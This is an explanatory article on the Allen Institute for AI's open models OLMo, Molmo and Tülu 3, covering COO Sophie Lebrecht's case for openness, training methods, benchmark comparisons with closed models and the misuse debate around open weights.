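# Sophie Lebrecht and Ai2's fully open models: OLMo, Molmo and Tülu

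## Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2 and the first OLMo release in 2024

Sophie Lebrecht was chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, from August 2023 until March 2026, and then moved to Microsoft. In those years Ai2 released three families of AI models along with much of the material used to make them: OLMo, which writes text; Molmo, which also takes in images; and Tülu, which covers the later stages of training. Most large AI companies keep such material private. The releases bear on continuing debates in the field about whether openly built models can come close to companies' private ones and whether publishing them is wise. Lebrecht has said little in public about the models. Most of Ai2's claims about them come from its papers and announcements, or from colleagues such as Ali Farhadi, who became its chief executive in 2023, and Hanna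 Hajishirzi, who led the OLMo project.

Lebrecht studied how people perceive images before moving into AI. She received a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from Brown University in 2011, according to The Org's career profile, *Sophie Lebrecht*. In 2012 she co-founded Neon Labs, which used neuroscience and machine learning to choose pictures for large publishers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sophie Lebrecht*. From 2017 she ran operations, and later strategy too, at Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spinout. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire, and Lebrecht worked at Apple as a machine learning manager until she joined Ai2. Farhadi, who had founded Xnor.ai and sold it to Apple, returned to Ai2 at the end of July 2023, shortly before Lebrecht joined.

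The institute was nine years old when they joined. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set it up in 2014. The Associated Press' *AI nonprofit CEO says 'closed nature' of most artificial intelligence research hinders* describes its mission as advancing AI for humanity's benefit.

### How developers make a language model, and how much they can publish

A language model learns by predicting each token in a very large collection of writing from the tokens before it. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. A model's size is given as its number of weights, also called parameters. This first and largest stage of training, pre-training, produces a model that can continue a text but is poor at following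 instructions. A later stage, post-training, uses much smaller sets of example answers and preferences to turn it into an assistant. During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at a given moment. They compare finished models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the best-known models when OLMo came out, were closed, so people could use them only through their developers' services. Meta's Llama 2 was an open-weight model. Anyone could download its weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, but Meta had not released the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code, logs, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation tools. Researchers can ask a closed model questions and read its answers. With open weights, they can also look inside the model and alter it. They need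 the training data to check whether an answer was already in it.

Companies have used the word "open" for most of this range. Dirk Groeneveld, an Ai2 engineer and the OLMo paper's first author, called it "an overloaded term" in an interview in OODA Loop's *AI2 open sources text-generating AI models*. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, eight months after OLMo's launch. It rests on the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025) summarises it as requiring public weights, code and data, and a licence that secures those freedoms. Many open-weight models fail to meet the licence requirement. Toscano, a Duke University student working with the Initiative, found that the licences for Llama and Alibaba's Qwen combine open-source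 language with limits on use. The first OLMo models met the new definition, according to TechCrunch's *Ai2 releases new language models competitive with Meta's Llama* (2024).

### What Ai2 released in February 2024

Ai2 published OLMo, short for "open language model", on 1 February 2024. There were four variants with about 7 billion parameters, which differed in architecture, training settings and hardware, and one with about 1 billion. These were small models even then. Ai2's *OLMo* (2024), the announcement, and the accompanying paper by Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), *OLMo*, list what came with them:

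- Dolma, the full pre-training collection, with the code that produced it and tools for searching it
- the weights, the training code and the measurements logged during training
- more than 500 checkpoints for each base model, one from every 1,000 training steps
- two post-trained versions of the 7-billion model, with the data and code for that stage
- the evaluation code and test suites

The code and weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The Dolma data collection has a separate licence, ODC-By, according to the paper *Dolma* (2024).

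According to the OLMo paper, Dolma holds about 2.7 trillion tokens, nearly all of them English. About 2.2 trillion come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GitHub code accounts for 342 billion, Reddit for 80 billion and scientific papers for 57 billion. Public-domain books and Wikipedia together add less than 10 billion. Ai2 filtered the raw text for language, quality and content, removed duplicates, and trained the models on a sample of 2 trillion tokens. It also published the means to reconstruct the order of the training data, so researchers can work out which text a model had been trained on at any checkpoint.

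Ai2 overstated how new OLMo was. In its announcement, quoted by GeekWire, it described releasing a model with its pre-training data and code as "something no open models of this scale offer today". Yet the OLMo paper credits two earlier projects, Pythia and BLOOM, with publishing data, code and checkpoints, and one of the Pythia models has 6.9 billion parameters. The paper also names LLM360, a group with similar aims. VentureBeat corrected an article that had called OLMo the first truly open-source model. Ai2 could fairly claim that OLMo performed better than its fully open predecessors.

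### Results against Llama 2

Groeneveld and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with six other downloadable models of about the same size on eight benchmarks of science knowledge, reading and common sense. The scores below are the percentages of questions for which the model rated the correct candidate answer as the most likely, rather than writing an answer itself.

| Benchmark | OLMo-7B | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
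|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 48.5 | 48.5 | 44.1 |
| ARC Easy | 65.4 | 69.5 | 61.9 |
| BoolQ | 73.4 | 80.2 | 61.1 |
| HellaSwag | 76.4 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| PIQA | 78.4 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| SciQ | 93.8 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| WinoGrande | 67.9 | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| Average | 69.3 | 70.5 | 63.0 |

OLMo-7B's average score was 1.2 points below Llama 2's, placing it fifth of the seven models compared. Pythia, an older fully open model, had trailed Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, by 7.5 points, so OLMo closed most of that gap at this size. The comparisons included no closed models, so they don't show how OLMo compared with GPT-4.

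Ai2's announcement described OLMo-7B as on par with Llama 2 on many generative and reading tasks and "slightly behind" on popular question-answering tests. The table fits that description only loosely, since OLMo's largest deficit is on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions about a passage. Small differences deserve little weight. Ai2 had to revise its first Llama figures upwards after finding that a stray space before each answer had lowered them, and the OLMo paper advises taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

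Ai2 post-trained OLMo-7B on Tülu 2, a mixture of example answers and preference data that it had assembled for Llama models. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and professional subjects, rose from 28.3, just above the 25 expected from guessing, to 46.2. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 46.8. On the ToxiGen test, OLMo-7B's share of toxic output fell from 81.4% to 1.7%.

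Giving both base models the same post-training makes for a fairer comparison. Llama 2 with the Tülu 2 mixture reached 50.7 on MMLU. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, it won 85.1% of the time, against 69.3% for OLMo. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest two reasons for OLMo's lower scores. The mixture was made for Llama, and Meta had reported that MMLU test questions leaked into Llama 2's pre-training data. The leak might explain some of the MMLU gap, but hardly the 16-point gap on AlpacaEval, which is a different test, so either the mixture suited OLMo badly or OLMo was the weaker base for a chatbot.

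### Lebrecht's argument for openness

Lebrecht gave her own reasons soon after the launch, in an interview that Runtime published as *AI2's Sophie Lebrecht*. She cited understanding and safety, and did not say that OLMo matched closed models.

Lebrecht began by saying that to explain why a model behaves as it does, people have to understand the data it learned from. When companies release only the model, she said, people can't see "what's under the hood". Hajishirzi made the same point in Ai2's press release, comparing work without training data to studying the solar system without a telescope.

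In the OLMo paper, Groeneveld and colleagues measured how well OLMo-7B predicts text from many kinds of source. It outperformed all six comparison models on one large collection of scraped web pages but learned less efficiently on Wikipedia and scientific papers. They suggest the likely cause is that nearly 89% of its pre-training data came from Common Crawl. An outsider could not check such a guess for Llama 2. The *Dolma* paper reports a direct test of the data's effect, in which a later version of the collection improved benchmark results considerably while the model design stayed the same. Outside researchers, including groups at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins that Ai2 has cited, have since used the open data too.

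Open data also helps researchers detect leaked test questions. Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* gave as a reason for the release that researchers can check whether a model has learned a skill or memorised the answers to a test. The public knows about the MMLU leak in Llama 2 because Meta disclosed it, but anyone can search Dolma for such leaks.

However, the Tülu 2 mixture includes text that other models generated, as the OLMo paper acknowledges, and where those models are closed, researchers cannot trace behaviour all the way back to data. The base model is therefore easier to explain than the chatbot that people would talk to. It is also unclear how much researchers can learn about far larger models from one with 7 billion parameters. Lebrecht's argument requires some of what they learn from OLMo to hold for models like GPT-4, though it does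 not require OLMo to be as good.

Asked about people who want to forbid open models, she said that before governments can regulate generative AI, someone has to work out how to evaluate it, which is still an open scientific problem. Older AI systems made predictions that people could mark right or wrong, such as whether the object in a picture was a red ball. A chatbot's reply has to be appropriate to the task and to the person asking, which is much harder to score. The OLMo paper supports this point, acknowledging that many of its own benchmarks do not represent how people use chatbots. But this is a weaker argument for releasing training data than her first, because judging whether a reply is appropriate mostly requires the reply, and researchers can collect replies from closed models. Access to training data helps with some parts of evaluation, such as ruling out memorised answers.

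Later in the interview she said that AI is "maybe one of the first times" that a technology has advanced faster than people's understanding of it. That claim is doubtful, since engineers built steam engines for a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. But her conclusion that researchers should study these systems while the public is already using them does not depend on AI being one of the first cases.

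In answering the question about forbidding open models, Lebrecht also addressed misuse. She argued that if only a few companies develop AI, too few people will learn how it works, and society will lack the experts it needs when a "bad actor" gets hold of it. She presented the risk of misuse, which is usually raised against open models, as a reason not to keep models closed.

### The misuse objection

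Critics of open models usually argue that developers lose control of a model once they release it. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Nobody can do any of that once people have downloaded the weights, and a user with modest skill can train away the developer's safety measures. OLMo users didn't even need to do this, because Ai2 published the base model, whose output on ToxiGen was 81.4% toxic, alongside the safer chat version. VentureBeat reported at the launch that some researchers, regulators and policymakers were attacking open AI, and cited a widely shared opinion piece in IEEE Spectrum titled "Open-Source AI is Uniquely Dangerous".

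In November 2026, the company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for testing computer defences, after attackers abused it. Independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The case shows how little a withdrawal achieves, though it concerns ordinary software and not model weights.

In February 2024, TechCrunch asked Groeneveld whether OLMo's potential for abuse worried him. He granted that people might use open models inappropriately, but he thought the benefits were greater. He said that openness leads to technical advances and "more ethical models", that verification and reproduction require access to the whole system, and that wider access counters a growing concentration of power. He did not estimate the size of the harms or the benefits. The OLMo paper makes a narrower argument that is easier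 to assess. It argues that comparable models were already available under very permissive licences, so a stricter licence for OLMo would not have removed the overall risk.

That reply is convincing for OLMo in 2024. An attacker who could download Llama 2 gained little from a model that did slightly worse on most tests. Judging by Nathan Lambert's account, Ai2's later models did not change this much. Lambert, who worked on them, wrote in *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects when he left, that they were "far from the frontier in performance" even for their size. The reply is much weaker as a general principle, because every developer but the first can use it, including the developer of a dangerous model that is only marginally better than the last one.

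By 2026 the strongest open-weight models had become useful to attackers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that they were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed models, which gave criminals more options outside monitored services. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell illicit access to models through the developers' own services, so keeping weights private had made misuse harder but had not prevented it. Martin's report names six of the frameworks but none of the models, so it does not show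 that anyone used OLMo.

The same report gives some evidence against Lebrecht's claim about experts. The NCSC said that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Defending against this wave required people to patch systems and protect their passwords and keys, but very few of them needed to know how to train a language model. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, had also warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Her argument looks stronger over a longer period. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that capable open models make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack, and building the defensive tools requires people with enough expertise.

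Nearly all of this risk comes from the weights, which give anyone who downloads them a working model. Dolma is a very large collection of text from sources that were already public, and training a model on it takes a lot of hardware. Ai2 trained OLMo-7B once on 216 NVIDIA A100 processors and once on as many as 1,024 AMD processors. The code and training recipe could help a well-funded group build something stronger, and that concern grows as the recipes improve. But for a model of OLMo's ability, going from open-weight to fully open added little to what an attacker could do, and it supplied the data that Lebrecht's argument depends on. A critic who accepts Llama 2 therefore has little reason to object to OLMo over misuse.

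Publishing the data can harm people, mainly those whose writing Ai2 collected, even if no one misuses the model. Groeneveld and colleagues write that the data probably contains personal information, copyrighted text and toxic language, because no filter removes all of it.

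## Molmo in September 2024: an open vision model compared with closed ones

On 25 September 2024, Ai2 announced Molmo, a family of vision-language models, which take images as well as text and reply in text. The largest of the four versions has 72 billion parameters. Ai2 had people create much of Molmo's training data from scratch, whereas it had gathered most of OLMo's training text from the web. It also compared Molmo directly with the leading closed models, which it had not done with OLMo.

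Ai2's claims for Molmo grew stronger over the following weeks. In its press release, *Introducing Molmo*, Ai2 wrote that the 72-billion-parameter version "compares favorably" with GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4V was OpenAI's older vision model, and GPT-4o had since replaced it as the standard for comparison. In its October newsletter, Ai2 (2024) wrote that Molmo outperforms GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro "across 11 benchmarks".

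Lebrecht is the press release's listed contact and one of about 50 co-authors on the accompanying paper. The quotations in the release are from Matt Deitke, the lead researcher, and Ani Kembhavi, a senior director of research. Lebrecht has made no known public statement about Molmo, so the claims in this section come from Ai2 and her colleagues.

### How Molmo reads an image

Molmo joins two existing models with a small new part (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024, *Molmo and PixMo*). The first model is an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers. All four versions of Molmo use CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that accepts only small square images, 336 pixels on a side. Molmo's software therefore makes a shrunken copy of the whole picture and also cuts the picture into up to 12 squares. The squares overlap so that a word at the edge of one keeps some of its surroundings.

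The encoder produces numbers for each small patch of a square. The new part, called the connector, merges neighbouring patches in groups of four and converts the results into tokens the language model can process, 144 for each square. The language model receives these image tokens along with the user's question and answers as it would for text alone.

Ai2 trained the combined model in two stages, first to write captions and then to answer questions, point at objects and do other tasks. Both large parts had already been trained, which reduced the computing needed. The 72-billion-parameter version took about 12,500 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, and a 7-billion-parameter version took about 2,300.

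### PixMo and the decision to avoid closed vision models

The cheapest way to get detailed captions is to have a closed model write them. Many of the strongest open-weight vision models were trained on such captions, and Deitke and colleagues regard them as, in effect, distillations of the closed models. Researchers who train models this way do not learn how to build a good one from scratch. The practice also limits what researchers can learn from open data, as with the Tülu 2 mixture used for OLMo.

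Ai2 instead asked annotators to describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. People who type descriptions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and they can paste in a chatbot's answer. Speaking produced more detail in less time, and the recording proved that a person had done the work. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model tidied it. The resulting captions cover 712,000 images and average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older, widely used dataset. They form the core of PixMo, the seven datasets Ai2 built for Molmo.

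The ban applied only to models that process images. Text-only models also drafted answers to annotators' questions and wrote the code for hundreds of thousands of artificial charts, tables and documents.

Deitke and colleagues measured how the ban affected performance. They had GPT-4o caption the same images, trained a 7-billion-parameter version on its captions, and got an average of 77.5 on their 11 benchmarks, against 76.9 with the human captions. Raters preferred the version trained on GPT-4o's captions in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. The version trained on human captions did slightly better on a test of caption quality. The spoken descriptions therefore let Ai2 avoid relying on closed models with almost no loss in performance.

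Ai2 emphasized how little data Molmo needed, claiming in a post on X quoted by VentureBeat that it used "1000x less data" than its closed rivals. The press release gives the size of Molmo's training set as slightly under 1 million images, and in it Kembhavi draws a comparison with the billions of images on which developers typically train such models. That figure leaves out much of the data behind Molmo. The second training stage used about 3 million images, many of them computer-drawn, and CLIP had already been trained on a web-scale collection before Ai2 used it. The developers of the closed models had not released their data, so outsiders could not check how much those models had used. The claim is reasonable if it means that Ai2 needed few new images to turn existing models into a good vision-language model.

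Molmo also learned to point from PixMo. Annotators marked every instance of an object in a picture, producing 2.3 million question-point pairs. When asked where something is, Molmo gives the object's horizontal and vertical position as numbers from 0 to 100, which the demo showed as pink dots. A GeekWire reporter tried it on a photograph of the family fridge. Molmo found the ketchup bottle, which was facing backwards, but missed a beer at the back of the lowest shelf.

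Pointing improves counting because Molmo numbers its points, and the last number is the total. In one experiment, a model that only gave a count was right 80.2% of the time on Ai2's counting test, while one that pointed first was right 86.3% of the time. A model that gave the count first and pointed afterwards scored 77.6%.

Adding one missing kind of data can make a large difference, as it did for reading clocks. Ai2 generated 826,000 pictures of clock faces for PixMo. Molmo-72B then told the time correctly in 65.6% of cases on photographs and film stills of real clocks, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

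### Benchmarks and human preferences

The newsletter's 11 benchmarks are 10 established tests and PixMo-Count, a counting test that Ai2 made. The table gives scores for the largest Molmo, GPT-4o and Molmo-7B-O, a smaller version that uses Ai2's OLMo as its language model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Molmo-72B | GPT-4o | Molmo-7B-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | science diagrams | 96.3 | 94.2 | 90.7 |
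| ChartQA | charts | 87.3 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| VQA v2.0 | everyday photographs | 86.5 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| DocVQA | documents | 93.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| InfographicVQA | infographics | 81.9 | 79.2 | 70.0 |
| TextVQA | text in photographs | 83.1 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| RealWorldQA | real-world scenes | 75.2 | 75.4 | 67.5 |
| MMMU | university subjects | 54.1 | 69.1 | 39.3 |
| MathVista | mathematics with images | 58.6 | 63.8 | 44.5 |
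| CountBenchQA | counting | 91.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| PixMo-Count | counting | 85.2 | 59.6 | 83.3 |
| Average | | 81.2 | 78.5 | 74.6 |

The newsletter's wording is true of the average score but not of every test. GPT-4o beat Molmo-72B on three tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro on two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four. All three closed models were ahead on MMMU and MathVista, which require the most knowledge and reasoning. Without PixMo-Count, Molmo's average lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 2.7 points to about a third of a point.

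Molmo had also been trained, in its second stage, on the training questions for seven of these 11 tests, though not on the test questions themselves. Deitke and colleagues warn that such training can change scores significantly. GPT-4o scored higher than Molmo on three of the other four tests, narrowly on RealWorldQA and clearly on MMMU and MathVista. The closed models may have had similar training, but their developers have not disclosed the data needed to check.

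For the second comparison, Ai2 showed about 870 raters an image, a question and the answers of two unnamed models, and they picked the answer they preferred or declared a tie. They made more than 325,000 such comparisons across 27 models, using about 15,000 questions. Ai2 converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. GPT-4o came first with 1079 and Molmo-72B second with 1077, which is a tie for practical purposes.

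Molmo did less well on Chatbot Arena, an independent public site where visitors ask their own questions and vote on the answers. In November 2024, Molmo-72B had a rating of 1115 and the May version of GPT-4o had 1213, a gap at which Molmo would beat GPT-4o about 36% of the time. Thirteen versions of closed models ranked above Molmo-72B, although it was narrowly the best of the downloadable models.

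Deitke and colleagues report this ranking in their appendix and attribute the difference from their own results to the types of question. Their study included many questions on counting and image description, which are strengths of Molmo, and the workers who wrote the questions had also annotated its training data. Chatbot Arena is therefore the better guide to how Molmo would do with the general public. Ai2's study shows that Molmo could match GPT-4o on the kinds of task it had trained for.

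At the launch, Farhadi made a looser claim than the newsletter did. According to GeekWire, he told reporters, "Open and closed are getting very, very close together," but cautioned that he was no fan of the benchmarks because of their scientific flaws.

### How open each version was

The four versions share an image encoder and the PixMo data but have different language models.

| Version | Language model | Status of the language model | Image encoder |
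|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoE-1B | Ai2's OLMoE-1B-7B | fully open | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Molmo-7B-O | Ai2's OLMo-7B, a preview version | fully open | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Molmo-7B-D | Alibaba's Qwen2 7B | open-weight | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Molmo-72B | Alibaba's Qwen2 72B | open-weight | OpenAI's CLIP |

OpenAI never released the data behind CLIP, so none of the four models was fully open. The two Qwen2 versions were less open still, because Alibaba had kept back the text used to train the language model. Even so, the paper's copy of the Chatbot Arena ranking labels Molmo-72B "Fully Open". On launch day, Ai2 released the weights, a demo and the code for running the models, and promised the PixMo datasets and training code for later.

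Ai2 could have replaced CLIP, whose training data was not public, with MetaCLIP, an encoder with public training data that did about as well in the paper's tests. Ai2 promised a version of Molmo that combined MetaCLIP with OLMo. The language model was harder to replace. Molmo-7B-O, which used OLMo, and Molmo-7B-D, which used Qwen2, had nearly the same size and training, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what Qwen2 contributed. The OLMo version averaged 2.7 points lower. It scored almost the same on everyday photographs and slightly higher on one counting test, but 6 points lower on MMMU and 7 points lower on MathVista.

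Molmo-72B's results are therefore good evidence for open vision data. They show that a nonprofit could add vision to a strong language model without copying a closed vision model, and rival GPT-4o on many image tasks. They are weak evidence about fully open models, because Ai2 had no fully open language model of that size to use instead of Qwen2. The closest to a fully open competitor was Molmo-7B-O, which trailed GPT-4o by 3.9 points on average and by 30 on MMMU. Some of that gap is due to its small size, but the results don't show how much. Ai2 relied on another company's open-weight model again two months later, for Tülu 3.

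### Reception and later versions

Much of the press took the performance claims at face value. Ai2's newsletter quoted TechCrunch's verdict that Molmo "shows open source can meet, and beat, closed multimodal models". VentureBeat called the models "entirely open" before Ai2 had released the data. It also mistakenly gave Molmo-72B's AI2D score, 96.3, as its DocVQA score, which put the model ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on reading documents. The correct DocVQA scores are 93.5 for Molmo-72B and 95.2 for Claude.

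Analysts interviewed for TechTarget's *Allen Institute for AI launches open multimodal models* were more guarded. David Nicholson of Futurum Group said that truly open vendors usually sacrifice performance, and that "unless they completely made this up", Ai2's results were remarkable. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner welcomed the open data but thought Ai2 still had to build a community around the models and address business needs.

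Meta released its downloadable vision models, Llama 3.2 Vision, on the same day as Molmo. Nathan Lambert, an author of the Molmo paper, compared the two in *Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo*, published on Interconnects. Molmo scored 1 to 4 points higher on mathematics, charts, diagrams and documents, while Llama scored 6 points higher on MMMU. Lambert concluded that Molmo was the better image model and Llama the better text model, "maybe even much better". Molmo's Apache 2.0 licence was also far less restrictive than Meta's.

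Lambert was stricter than VentureBeat about the word "open". He declined to call Molmo open-source because Ai2 had built it from models that weren't open-source themselves, but he considered it "by far the closest vision model to being so".

Molmo 2 followed in December 2025 and extended the family to video and sets of images. It can mark when and where something happens and follow an object from frame to frame. Ai2 (2025) built nine new datasets for it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions use Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to The Letter Two (2025), and a 7-billion-parameter version uses Olmo. On its current model page, *Molmo*, Ai2 describes the Olmo version as fully open but recommends the 8-billion-parameter version, which still depends on Alibaba's model, as its strongest for video.

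Ai2 released Molmo 3 on 3 December 2026, nine months after Lebrecht left. The model adds an understanding of three-dimensional space (Wiggers, *Molmo 3*, 2026). In Ai2's own comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 13 visual abilities, which include judging distances and the direction a surface faces. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported the comparison in its article on the launch, *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026). As with the first Molmo, Ai2 released the weights before the training code.

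## Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, November 2024 to March 2025

On 21 November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, a recipe for post-training language models, along with the data, the code and two finished models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Companies shared little about their post-training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that just before the release, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data.

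At this launch, Lebrecht made her strongest known claim about performance, that with the recipe "you can be as good as the closed models", according to The Letter Two's *Ai2 Releases Tulu 3 to Unlock the Open-Source Post-Training Black Box* (2024). She said that companies had kept post-training "under lock and key" because it makes models "usable and sellable". She also said that users of Tülu 3 would not have to raise "a ton of money" for computing.

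### The Tülu 3 recipe

Ai2 began by choosing prompts for the skills it wanted the models to have, such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and refusing unsafe requests. Many came from public datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team had GPT-4o write problems to fill the gaps. To keep them varied, each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a machine learning researcher. The team then searched the training prompts for leaked test questions. It counted a question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training prompt. Using this check, the team removed 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset.

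The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate about 939,000 example answers. Examples for a skill mostly affect that skill. When the team left out the mathematics data, the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while most other scores hardly changed. Training on a narrow mixture of examples can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Hajishirzi told The Letter Two about a model that, after training on hard science questions, made mistakes when asked who Barack Obama is. Lebrecht compared this to a student who picks a college major and forgets other school subjects.

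Preference tuning then trains the model to tell better answers from worse ones. For most prompts, Ai2 collected answers from four models, and GPT-4o rated each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected answer. The 8B model trained on about 271,000 such pairs and the 70B model on about 334,000. The method, direct preference optimisation, compares how likely the model is to give each answer with how likely it was at the start of the stage, then adjusts the weights to favour the preferred answer. Ai2 corrected for length because judges tend to rate long answers higher.

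### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The final stage replaces the judge with an automatic checker. The model writes answers to about 30,000 prompts, and a program checks whether the final number is right or whether the reply obeys a rule, such as having exactly three paragraphs. Training then tries to maximise this quantity:

E[v(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The reward v is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training, π, has drifted from the model at the start of the stage, π₀. It is the average, over answers generated by π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π₀'s. β sets how heavily drift is penalized, and Ai2 used 0.05 for the 8B model.

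Suppose the starting model solves 60% of the problems. It has not drifted, so its total is 10 × 0.60 = 6. If training raises its success rate to 70% with a drift of 8, the total rises to 7 − 0.05 × 8 = 6.6. A version that solves 72% with a drift of 30 totals 7.2 − 0.05 × 30 = 5.7, less than the starting model. The penalty matters because a model can get better at checkable problems while getting worse at other tasks. Lambert and colleagues found that more drift usually went with lower average scores across all their tests.

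The Tülu 3 paper acknowledges that others had already trained models on checked mathematics answers. Ai2 extended the idea to instruction following, named it and included it in a general training recipe.

This stage raised the 8B model's average only from 64.7 to 65.1 and left the 70B model's at 76.2, whereas preference tuning had added about 4 points to each. The effect looked larger on the later 405-billion-parameter version, whose score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 59.9 to 67.3, though nearly half of that rise made up for a drop from 63.4 during preference tuning. Ai2's February 2025 newsletter highlighted the larger effect as similar to what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found with its R1 model. Ai2 stopped after only 75 training steps for lack of computing power, while the score was still improving.

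### Results at 8B and 70B

On the 12 tests that guided its development, Tülu 3 70B averaged 76.2, while Meta's post-trained version of the same Llama 3.1 model averaged 74.1. Anthropic's and OpenAI's small, cheap closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, averaged 75.3 and 69.6. Tülu 3 8B averaged 65.1, just above GPT-3.5 Turbo at 64.7 but below Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B at 66.5, though the paper's abstract lists Qwen 2.5 among the models that Tülu 3 surpassed.

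Tülu 3 70B's lead over Claude is doubtful. Ai2 took one of Claude's scores from Anthropic's documents and estimated another statistically from the rest of the table. On the other ten tests, Claude averages 76.5 and Tülu 76.2. The lead over GPT-4o mini is more certain. Tülu still leads by 76.4 to 74.2 without two estimated scores and a reading test that GPT-4o mini did badly on because of formatting problems.

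Ai2 also kept back seven tests that the team did not look at during development. Meta's versions scored higher on these, by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B and 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B. Lambert and colleagues note that Meta may have used some of these tests in its own development, which would favour Llama. The 12 development tests favour Tülu 3 for the same reason. Both recipes started from the same pre-trained models, so I would call them about level overall, which is still a good result for a recipe that anyone can copy.

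That second comparison did not include the closed models, so Lebrecht's claim has support only for small closed models on tests that Ai2 had prepared for. In his launch post, also titled *Tülu 3*, Nathan Lambert made the narrower claim that anyone could bring Llama 3.1 up to the level of "the original versions of" GPT-4 on tasks they care about.

Her point about money is better supported. A small company could afford the final training runs, which took roughly 860 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 7,300 for the 70B model. But those figures exclude experiments, as well as the pre-training that Meta had already paid for.

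Lebrecht also said that regulated industries could move beyond trials because Tülu 3 "will be certified for safe use". She named no certifying body, and the safety results were mixed. Tülu 3 70B averaged 88.3 on six safety tests, well above the 76.5 for Meta's version. But it refused only 67.7% of one set of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to persuade a model to ignore its rules, down from 93.7% at the supervised fine-tuning stage.

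### The 405B version against DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o

Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to the largest Llama 3.1 model and released the resulting model on 30 January 2025, while DeepSeek was dominating the news. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025) claimed "competitive or superior performance" to DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. The February newsletter called the model "on par with GPT-4o".

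| Benchmark | Subject | Tülu 3 405B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | school and professional subjects | 87.0 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| PopQA | obscure facts | 55.5 | 44.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| BigBenchHard | reasoning | 88.6 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 67.3 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 95.5 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
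| HumanEval | coding | 95.9 | 94.6 | 97.0 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | coding, stricter checks | 92.9 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 86.0 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | chat quality | 51.4 | 53.5 | 65.0 | 38.5 |
| Safety | six safety tests | 86.7 | 72.2 | 90.9 | 86.8 |
| Average without safety | | 80.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

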